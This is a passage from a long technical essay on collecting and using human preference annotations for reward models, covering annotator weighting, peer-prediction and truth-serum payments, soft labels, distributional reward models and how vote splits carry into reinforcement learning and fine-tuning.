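This objection has little force against weighting votes about the Sieve. It applies more to disagreements caused by style or vague prompts, which Zhang and colleagues found to be most of the disagreements in the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used. The people running a project therefore need to know what a dispute is about and who is entitled to decide it before they weight annotators' votes.

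Checking how often annotators agree with each other can reveal many of these minorities. People who guess agree with everyone about half the time. In the necklace example, the three minority annotators agree with each other on 82% of pairs and with any member of the majority on only 18%. If annotators with low scores agree with each other this often, the project should read their rationales before reducing their weights, because their votes look the same whether they share a taste or a misunderstanding.

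### Credentials and equal votes

A project could give more weight to annotators with better credentials instead of estimating their expertise. Phan opposes this, although his cross-review procedure records credentials for later analysis. His example is a professional with thirty years of experience who disagrees with one who has five. The veteran may have the better framework, but may also have missed recent evidence, and the younger colleague may know a different culture. Automatic weights would favour the veteran in all these cases and reproduce the profession's hierarchy in the training data.

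This is a good argument against weighting by title or seniority, and the studies of eye doctors support it to some extent, since individual retina specialists did only slightly better than general ophthalmologists. It's a weaker argument against weighting by measured accuracy, because if the thirty-year veteran has missed recent evidence, a test with known answers would show it and lower her weight. A project could use MultiPref, whose annotators include both domain experts and others, to check directly how well expert status predicts accuracy on the factual pairs.

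The reply to Phan is that equal votes are also a choice of weights, and they are the best choice only if everyone is equally accurate. When three annotators who are each right 60% of the time outvote one who is right 90% of the time, the winning answer has a 27% chance of being right. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues more generally that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values.

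Phan's procedure also weights people by their credentials, since it admits only qualified experts to the pool and so gives everyone else a weight of zero. He also suggests using the recorded credentials to decide whom to include in future pools, which would change the influence of different groups without changing how each person's vote counts.

Equal weighting can mean giving the same weight to each label or to each annotator. If every label counts the same, someone who labels 2,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 200. Ghafouri and colleagues averaged the changes in people's repeated scores both per case and per person, and the results differed by less than a point. The difference could be much larger in a dataset where a few prolific annotators share an unusual taste.

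One practical advantage of equal votes is that anyone can see how they produced the result. Estimated weights depend on the model, the starting guess and the other annotators, and few people could explain to an annotator why her vote counted for less. A project that stores the individual votes can calculate the result both ways and look at the pairs where the winner changes. If these are mostly questions about doses or algorithms, a specialist can check a sample to see which version is right more often. If they are mostly about length or tone, the weights are probably favouring one taste over another, and I would keep the equal votes.

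## Pay, checks and credit for careful review

Lower weights reduce a careless annotator's influence, but they don't give anyone a reason to be careful. Careful reviewing takes time, so annotators who are paid a fixed sum per item earn less per hour when they do it. Suppose a project pays $0.10 for each review. A reviewer who takes 28 seconds per review, the average for a judgment in the VariErr project, earns just under $13 an hour. A reviewer who approves everything after five seconds earns $72 an hour. Such a reviewer is hard to detect because most rationales deserve approval. In VariErr, peers accepted 83% of them.

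### Stock phrases and machine-written rationales

Asking reviewers to justify their verdicts slows them down, but they can avoid the extra work by reusing the same sentence. Phan's example is "I rated this higher because the response was more helpful", repeated across hundreds of items. He expects peers to notice such phrases during cross-review, but that depends on the peers reading carefully, and they have the same reason to hurry.

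An annotator can pick an answer at random and ask a language model to defend it. The rationale can fit the item and sound thoughtful, and it will pass most reviews. But it doesn't show why the annotator chose the answer, so it can't help reviewers distinguish annotation errors from human label variation. Phan considers this risk highest for written justifications and lowest for choices and confidence scores.

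*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to IBTimes Australia's summary of the report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The guidelines describe AI detectors as unreliable and instruct reviewers not to use them, but to look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. One contractor who had worked for several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. These accounts are evidence that the problem exists, but they don't measure how common it is.

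The newest measurements come from Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). In July and August 2025, they ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

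The flagged cases are only suspected, and the task was a survey. Someone who only clicks on the better answer has no text to paste, so the figures are a better guide to written rationales than to labels. The gap between platforms matters more than either percentage. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), an earlier study of Mechanical Turk, estimated that 33 to 46% of workers used a model to summarise texts.

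Asking people directly whether they used a model gives inconsistent results. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using one for the survey. But the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used one for some of their survey work, after the researchers promised that this would not affect their eligibility for future studies.

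Fast work is also a poor sign of model use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6, although the difference was not statistically significant.

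Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk used a model even though copy and paste was blocked, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, they flagged four people in the ordinary survey and nobody in a version that asked participants not to use AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the request is easy to add.

### Test items with known answers

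Projects usually check for careless work by mixing in items whose correct answers they already know. Phan puts the usual share at about 5%, so an annotator who labels 200 pairs sees 10 test items. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, someone who clicks at random passes 5% of the time. But an annotator who is right 80% of the time fails 32% of the time, so a project should collect more test results before it dismisses anyone.

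Test items suit the Sieve question but not the necklace pair, which has no answer key. If the project uses the majority's choice as the key, annotators who prefer short answers will fail for reporting their taste honestly. They will soon learn to guess what the majority likes, and the resulting agreement will look like good data.

A project can still test whether someone has read a contested item. For example, it can show reviewers a rationale that praises the short necklace answer for comparing prices, although the answer never mentions prices. Any careful reviewer should reject this rationale, whichever answer they prefer. The test doesn't measure how much thought reviewers give to the preference itself, and a reviewer who pastes everything into a chatbot may pass it.

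### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay annotators when there is no answer key. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original version, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. The system uses each annotator's report to predict what another annotator, chosen at random, will report, and pays the first annotator more if the prediction is good.

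Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 rationales carefully. Both call 60 of them sound and 10 unsound, and they disagree on the other 30. When one reviewer finds a rationale sound, the other agrees 80% of the time. When one finds it unsound, the other still calls it sound 60% of the time.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would make matters worse. A reviewer who has found a problem has a 60% chance of being paid if they hide it and a 40% chance if they report it. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees with a careful reviewer 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a second careful reviewer.

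Peer prediction pays instead for how well a report predicts the colleague's. After a "sound" report, the system puts the chance of a "sound" report from the colleague at 80%, and after an "unsound" report at 60%. Let p be the probability that it gave to what the colleague actually reported. With a payment of 20 + 10 ln(p) cents, the amounts are:

| Reviewer's report | Colleague reports "sound" | Colleague reports "unsound" |
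|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 17.8 cents | 3.9 cents |
| "Unsound" | 14.9 cents | 10.8 cents |

A reviewer who has found a problem now expects to earn 0.6 × 14.9 + 0.4 × 10.8 = 13.3 cents for reporting it and 12.2 cents for hiding it. A reviewer who has found no problem expects 15.0 cents for an honest report and 14.1 cents for a false one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that each reviewer expects to earn the most by being honest if everyone else is honest.

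But if everyone writes "sound" without reading, each earns 17.8 cents, while honest reviewers average 14.6. A reviewer who reports a problem when everyone else writes "sound" earns only 14.9 cents, so this is also an equilibrium, and it pays more than honest reviewing for less work. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants used closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

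In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a variant in which the bonus depends on how often two reviewers agree on the same rationale, minus how often one's verdict on a rationale matches the other's verdict on a different one. For the honest reviewers this is 70% minus 62.5%, so they earn a bonus. If everyone always writes "sound", both figures are 100% and the bonus is zero. However, reviewers can still earn it by approving every long rationale or by asking the same chatbot, because these shortcuts also make them agree more often on the same rationale than on different ones.

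The reward for effort is also tiny. In the example, a reviewer who approves everything while the others are honest earns 14.3 cents, about a quarter of a cent less than an honest one. To make careful reading worth an extra 5 cents, the project would have to multiply the differences in the table by about 19. The pay for a "sound" verdict would then vary by about $2.60 depending on which colleague the system happened to pick, which few annotators would consider fair.

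Fixed bonuses can remove the incentive to report honestly. If the project pays a bonus only for scores above 15 cents, nobody who reports a problem can earn it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, study this weakness and look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of earning the bonus, whatever the threshold. They find that no existing mechanism guarantees this without strong assumptions, and propose a new one for questions with two possible answers.

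### Bayesian truth serum

The system in this example has to know in advance how often reviewers agree. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gets that information from the annotators by asking each of them to choose an answer and predict how others will choose. Like the surprisingly popular rule, it favours answers that are more common than people predicted, but it uses them to set payments. The score for an answer is

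$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share choosing it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is geometric. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), 50% of people choose an answer that they had predicted only 25% would choose, which gives a score of ln 2, or 0.69. Annotators also lose points if their own prediction is inaccurate.

The score encourages honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Suppose annotators know that either 80% or 40% of people prefer the short necklace answer, and they consider both equally likely at first. An annotator who prefers it then has reason to believe the higher figure, and expects 67% to agree. One who prefers the long answer expects only 50% to choose the short one. If everyone else is honest, the scores for each choice are:

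| Annotator's choice | If 80% prefer short | If 40% prefer short | Expected by someone who prefers short | Expected by someone who prefers long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.24 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| Long | −0.59 | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

Under truth serum scoring, annotators expect a higher score for reporting their real preference, even if they believe they are in the minority. This makes truth serum better suited than test items to questions of taste.

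It also has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone tosses a coin and predicts a 50–50 split, both answers score zero in a large group, and no one can do better by answering honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that a group's scores add up to zero when answers and predictions have equal weight. A group of annotators who read every item carefully would then earn no more on average than a group who tossed coins.

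According to the same paper, truth serum can fail to reward honesty when only three people answer, a common number for preference pairs. An annotator who predicts 0% for an answer that someone then chooses also gets an infinitely low score, so a project would have to keep predictions between, say, 1% and 99%.

### Do these payments work in practice?

Researchers usually use these payments when they can't check the answers, so it's hard to tell whether the payments helped. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes this point about studies of topics such as criminal conduct and questionable research practices. In one study, psychologists were told that truth serum would reward honest answers about their own misconduct with payments to charity. Few participants in such a study are likely to work through the formula, so any effect may come only from the promise of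 a reward for honesty.

Studies of what people would pay for a product provide a better test, because researchers can compare the answers with real purchases. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews this work and finds very few uses of truth-serum instructions, with mixed results. In one study, the instructions removed the bias for only one of the tested goods. In another, they worked better than a solemn oath.

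Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen published an experiment in 2011 that is closer to annotation. They compared social and financial incentives for people analysing the content of websites. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about their peers' answers and had money at stake, while most other incentives had weak effects. This supports the general idea but doesn't show that the exact scoring formula matters.

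Projects can also pay for the rationales themselves. In a study of fairness judgments, *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), the top 10% of participants by truth-serum score earned a $5 bonus, and so did the 10% who wrote the most detailed and persuasive rationales. The second bonus gives people a reason to write more than a stock phrase, but it also rewards detailed, persuasive text, which chatbots write well. A preference project could instead ask judges to reward rationales that identify something specific in the answers, after checking that it is there.

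### Expert valuation as feedback and credit

Phan argues that experts have little reason to write careful rationales if the project will reduce their work to a majority label and discard the reasons. He adds that they are training a system that may replace them, and that nobody can easily tell a thoughtful judgment from one that just meets the rubric. He concludes that the sensible response is to do the minimum.

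He therefore proposes valuing experts' work in the second sense of "expert valuation". The project keeps every judgment on record and gives each expert a private dashboard. The dashboard shows the kinds of reasons they rely on most, where they often disagree with colleagues, and how their judgments change when they see an item again. Experts can also see what they earned and how the project used their work. Afterwards, they can contact colleagues whose reasoning impressed them, if both agree.

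Phan wants experts to be paid for the extra effort but leaves open whether their hourly rate should rise. At $40 an hour, the lower end of what he reports for specialists, a total of 40 minutes of cross-review by five experts would add about $27 per item. Paying by the hour would at least remove the reward for rushing. He also notes that paying per item discourages experts from admitting that a question is outside their field.

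Phan acknowledges that the proposal is untested, and he relies mainly on general research about motivation at work. The first group of experts would also have to do good work before there was enough data for useful reports. He hopes that they will find reading their colleagues' reasoning interesting enough to stay motivated until then.

Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested something close to Phan's main claim in a field experiment published in 2013. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers labelled medical images. Workers told that their labels would be thrown away did worse work than those told nothing about the project's purpose. Those told that they were helping cancer researchers did more work, but its quality did not change significantly. This suggests that Phan is right that discarding people's work does harm, but that recognition may not add much beyond avoiding that harm. Majority voting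 also discards less work than the first group was told to expect, since every vote still counts.

In experiments published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that paying crowdworkers more led them to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Specialists may respond differently, especially if they hurry because of low pay. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* quotes an AI trainer who defended using ChatGPT for the work in an interview with New Scientist, saying that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts.

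The evidence on feedback is weaker. In the *Cicero* experiments, annotators who had discussed earlier questions did somewhat better on new ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. A project could test Phan's idea directly by paying two groups of experts the same amount and giving reports to only one group. Other experts could then rate the rationales without knowing which group wrote them.

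### Writing for the profile

Experts who know that the project is profiling them may write to improve their profiles. A psychiatrist whose dashboard shows that she rarely mentions culture might add a sentence about it to every rationale, whether or not it influenced her choice. Phan recognises this risk. His reports describe experts without ranking them. Only the expert described sees each report, and clients get anonymous figures for the whole group. He also thinks that keeping up a false profile over hundreds of items would be harder than answering honestly.

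That last defence is weak now that a chatbot can add the missing sentence in seconds. One of the reports could also encourage conformity, because it tracks how well an expert's confidence matches agreement with colleagues. An expert with an unusual but settled taste would look overconfident on the necklace question.

Phan's plan also contradicts itself on privacy. He wants the reports to stay with the expert, but he wants junior annotators to leave with documented evidence of their development that they can use to find work. An annotator who expects to show the profile to an employer has a strong incentive to make it look good. A project could avoid most of this problem by keeping the detailed profile private and issuing a simple certificate of the hours worked and subjects covered.

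## Using reviewed items in training

A review changes a model only if the project uses its findings in the training data. Depending on what the review found, the project can correct the label, drop the pair, or keep the disagreement as a soft label, which records the share of support for each answer. It can also keep each annotator's preferences separate, or have someone write a new answer that addresses the dispute.

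| Finding | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator misread something or believed something false | The Sieve of Eratosthenes | Correct or remove that vote |
| The prompt lacks context | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | Add the context and label again, or write an answer that asks for it |
| Annotators have different tastes | The long and short necklace answers | Soft label, or separate preferences |
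| Annotators' values conflict | The speech on immigration | The developer's rule or, if there is none, separate preferences or a new answer |
| Nobody has a stable preference | Two similar greetings | Drop the pair, or use a soft label near one half |

Adding context can turn one contested pair into two clear ones. For example, one version of the "postgresql server" prompt could specify database practice and another could specify role-play. Dropping the pair would lose both examples. Dropping a pair makes more sense when both answers contain the same serious error, such as a dangerous drug dose, because either label would reward that error.

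### From votes to a reward gap

Let q be the share of votes for answer A and d the reward for A minus the reward for B. With s as the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, the soft-label loss is

$$L(d) = -q\log s(d) - (1-q)\log s(-d)$$

The slope of this loss is s(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when the predicted share s(d) equals the actual share q. That happens at d = ln(q/(1−q)), which for a three-to-two split is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A majority label sets q to 1, which makes the slope negative everywhere, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, as with the wedding pair.

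A review changes the target by changing q:

| Result of the review | Votes for A and B | q | Best d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five votes stand | 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| One vote for B is invalid | 3–1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| That annotator switches to A instead | 4–1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| One vote for A is invalid | 2–2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| An expert who chose A counts three times | 5–2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| An expert who chose B counts three times | 3–4 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
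| Both votes for B are invalid | 3–0 | 1.00 | No limit |

Removing one vote for B nearly triples the target, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects a rationale can seriously distort it. Removing both votes for B makes the soft label as extreme as a majority label, even though only three votes remain. Adding one imaginary vote to each side would then lower the target to 1.39.

Five votes are also a rough measure of what people in general prefer. If the public is evenly divided, five random annotators will still vote four to one or five to zero 38% of the time. These errors tend to cancel out over many similar pairs, but the training target for any one pair is imprecise.

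Huang and colleagues give disputed pairs less weight by multiplying their loss by a smaller number, but still train towards a single winner. This slows the growth of the gap between the two responses' scores without setting a point where it should stop. A soft label does set such a point, and when reliable annotators are evenly divided, the target gap is zero. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, an evenly divided pair still keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

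### Do soft labels help?

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on vote shares and on majority labels. They tested both kinds of model on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with known winners, and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

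| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better on both measures in three of the four comparisons, but the largest difference in accuracy, about four points, favoured majority labels. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) also found no benefit in *ResponseRank*. Their soft-label model scored 0.4 points below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.694).

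Kaufmann and colleagues prefer to use annotator agreement only to rank the pairs. If annotators agreed more on one pair than on another, training should give it a larger reward gap, but the vote doesn't determine the size of either gap. The method can also rank pairs by response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. In simulations with response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry training while using 61 to 83% of the data. However, low agreement doesn't always mean weak preferences, because half the annotators may strongly prefer one answer and half the other.

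Soft labels don't seem to help a reward model recognise contested pairs either. Zhang and colleagues trained on each vote separately, which has its lowest loss at the same reward gap as a soft label, and their models were no better than chance at recognising contested pairs.

The researchers also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, combined across annotators. Its average reward gap was 1.57 on pairs with an agreed winner and 0.86 on agreed ties. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, and 1.34 on those where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gaps on contested pairs were therefore closer to those on pairs with an agreed winner than to those on ties.

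On HelpSteer2, as on MultiPref, training on all votes narrowed the gaps between the two answers' scores even where people agreed. The Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the favoured answer fell from 0.75 to 0.72 on pairs with an agreed winner and from 0.67 to 0.63 on agreed ties. Fang and colleagues also found smaller gaps with soft labels, which they take as a sign that the model has absorbed the disagreement. An overall reduction is weak evidence of that, because a model that had absorbed the disagreement should show the largest reduction on contested pairs.

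### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues use a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between an annotator's rewards for A and B then has the mean μ_A − μ_B and the variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar answers similarly. During training, the researchers base ρ on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They count a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the predicted shares of these labels close to the actual shares.

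Suppose the mean difference is 0.2 in favour of A. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 65% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 26% will significantly prefer A and 20% will significantly prefer B. A model that gives each answer a single score would show the same small difference in both cases.

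The researchers find contested pairs by comparing the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. For HelpSteer2, they also built a classification model that predicts how many annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

They measure success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one.

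| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

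The best distributional model beats the best Bradley-Terry model by about 0.16 AUROC on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 still means getting about 35 of 100 such comparisons wrong. The method could be used to choose which pairs with a single label need more votes, but it is too unreliable to replace those votes.

The earlier method did worse partly because it used only the winner of each comparison. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted win probabilities unchanged, so winners alone cannot determine the scale. Zhang and colleagues solve this by comparing graded preferences with fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5.

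Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. On MultiPref, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, but gave no clear gain on PPE-P. The added labels came from another reward model or a language model, so the improvement may come from those models' quality ratings rather than from better handling of disagreement.

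A normal distribution has only one peak. If half the annotators rate an answer 1 and the other half rate it 5, the fitted peak is at 3, a score that nobody chose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each rating, although its main benchmarks measure accuracy rather than whether the predicted split matches a real split among annotators.

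Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use diffusion, a method better known from image generation. A small network turns random noise into a reward in several steps, and repeating this many times gives a distribution of rewards that can take any shape. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. But the version trained on preference pairs used the same target gap of 1 for every pair, so a narrow win and a unanimous one would be treated the same in training. This version can learn about disagreement only indirectly, for example from similar pairs with opposite winners.

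Predicting the degree of disagreement is hard in other tasks too. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models predicted higher variance for items on which people disagreed more, but the predictions clustered in the middle and barely separated moderate disagreement from high.

### Keeping annotators separate

*Jury Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, models individual annotators instead of the spread of their votes. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item, such as a possibly toxic comment. The user then chooses the jury's makeup, for example by setting the share of members from certain groups. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their votes and combines them.

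For preference data, a developer could choose a jury of pharmacists for questions about doses and a random sample of users for the necklace question. This makes the choice of whose judgment counts explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels. But the jurors' votes are predictions about people who may never have seen the item. The method also requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person to model their preferences.

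In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use only the vote shares to train several reward models, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B, three of five equally weighted models should prefer A and two should prefer B. A single model that prefers A gives it a share of 1 instead of 0.6, which is an error of 0.4 and a squared error of 0.16, while the group of five has no error.

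In experiments, groups of models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner could. However, the models in a group need not correspond to real people. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 60% prefer informal ones, these figures don't show how many prefer both. Different combinations of models can match the votes equally well, and some of the models may represent tastes that nobody has.

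### Why the trained model can still be one-sided

Even a reward model that predicts every vote share correctly can produce a language model that serves only the majority. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize reward, and response A gets a higher reward than response B whether 60% or 99% of people prefer A. Phan calls this the propagation problem, because information about disagreement reaches the reward model but not the language model.

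The size of the effect depends on a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the language model close to its starting point. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp(d/β). Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either, and d is 0.41, the correct gap for a three-to-two split:

| Penalty strength β | Share of A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
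| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the vote exactly. But on a pair where 95% of annotators agree, it also writes the worse answer 5% of the time, which may be too often if that answer contains a dangerous dose. Lowering β makes the worse answer rare, but also nearly eliminates answer B from the contested pair.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same difficulty. Its d is β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers. If β is 0.1, a soft label with a target d of 0.41 lets the odds of A rise 58-fold, which again gives A a probability of 98% if the two answers started out equally likely.

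Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, even when a distributional reward model predicts a range of rewards. Developers can use a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose the rewards for two answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for B. At the 10th percentile, A scores −0.92 and B scores 0.42. Training on the 10th percentile would therefore favour B, the answer that fewer people strongly dislike. This may suit advice to a distressed user, but on political questions it could reward bland answers.

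Fang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers and found that lower percentiles led to better choices. In reinforcement learning, quality fell quickly with majority labels and with the ordinary mean-and-variance model, but they don't report this decline for soft labels. They measured quality with another reward model that gives each answer a single score, so these results can't show whether the language model became less one-sided.

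Halpern and colleagues would train a separate language model for each of their reward models. A product could then show answers from several models, let users choose a model, or pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Random selection preserves the variety across all users, but someone who wants a short answer may still get a long one.

### Training on written answers

Phan proposes using reinforcement learning only for items on which experts agree. For contested items, the language model would instead learn to reproduce written answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This stage has no reward to maximise, so it cannot exaggerate a narrow majority in the same way, although a later round of reinforcement learning still could.

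He describes two versions. One turns each expert's judgment and reasons into a separate training example, so five psychiatrists produce five examples. Each can count for a fifth, to keep contested items from dominating training. But a model trained on three examples of one view and two of the other may confidently present a single view each time it answers, and only someone who asked repeatedly would see the disagreement. Phan's record also contains judgments of answers, which someone would have to turn into answers a user could read.

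The other version uses a single new answer that describes the disagreement. In Phan's template, the answer explains what a safety-minded approach and an approach based on building trust each recommend, and says that the panel split three to two. This would be useful to a trainee psychiatrist, but a suicidal user needs help rather than a report of the panel's vote. Five psychiatrists are also too few to show how the profession is divided.

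A project might resolve a dispute by writing a better answer instead of describing the disagreement. One psychiatrist in Phan's example preferred the safety-focused answer but found it too clinical, so a warmer version with the same safety measures might satisfy both sides. The project could check this by asking all five to compare the new version with the two originals. For the necklace question, the new answer could be short and offer to give more detail. Writing and checking such answers takes time, so a project could start with common types of dispute.

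Phan recognises the risk that the model will learn to sound uncertain without learning when uncertainty is appropriate. If most of the written answers say that experts disagree, the model may also say so about settled questions, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol. He suggests varying the answers with the type of disagreement and checking them against what the reviewers wrote. This should prevent stock phrases, but a model can still hedge when it shouldn't, using varied and specific language.

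Phan proposes testing the trained models on new contested items. The test should also include agreed items. A model that reports disagreement on 80% of contested items and 5% of agreed ones has learned a useful distinction, but one that reports it on 80% and 60% has mostly learned to mention disagreement as a matter of style.

Phan cites as a precedent a 2025 study by Chen et al. in *npj Digital Medicine*, which fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of how to handle illogical medical requests. The model's rejection rate for illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training data, rose from 12% to 100%. A few hundred examples can therefore change a model's behaviour beyond the cases it was trained on. But these requests were plainly illogical, so the model only had to learn to reject them, whereas Phan's model would have to judge whether a question is contested.

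Model evaluations could also penalise good answers to contested questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score answers to vague prompts out of 10. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. If the project uses such a judge to decide whether the new answers helped, the result may depend on which style of answer the judge scores higher.

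### Does reviewed data produce better models?

The evidence for using reviewed items in training is still indirect, and Phan's procedure is untested. Huang and colleagues achieved their gains on preference data with votes alone, and no one reviewed a rationale. *EVADE* used reviewed labels, but for natural language inference, and removing the errors that annotators had admitted to made the model worse.

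A direct test would collect cross-reviews for a set of contested preference pairs and train the same model on several versions of the data:

- majority labels
- the original vote shares
- vote shares without the votes that reviewers rejected
- vote shares without the same number of randomly chosen votes
- vote shares with extra votes, bought for the cost of the review

Removing random votes would show whether any gain comes from the reviewers' judgment or just from more one-sided targets. The version with extra votes would show whether the review was worth its cost. New annotators should then compare the models' answers, with specialists checking the facts, since a reward model trained on majority labels would favour the majority's taste. The project would need about 2,200 comparisons to detect a win rate of 53% reliably. It should report results separately for factual disputes and disputes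 about taste, because cross-review could improve answers about drug doses but make no difference to the necklace question.
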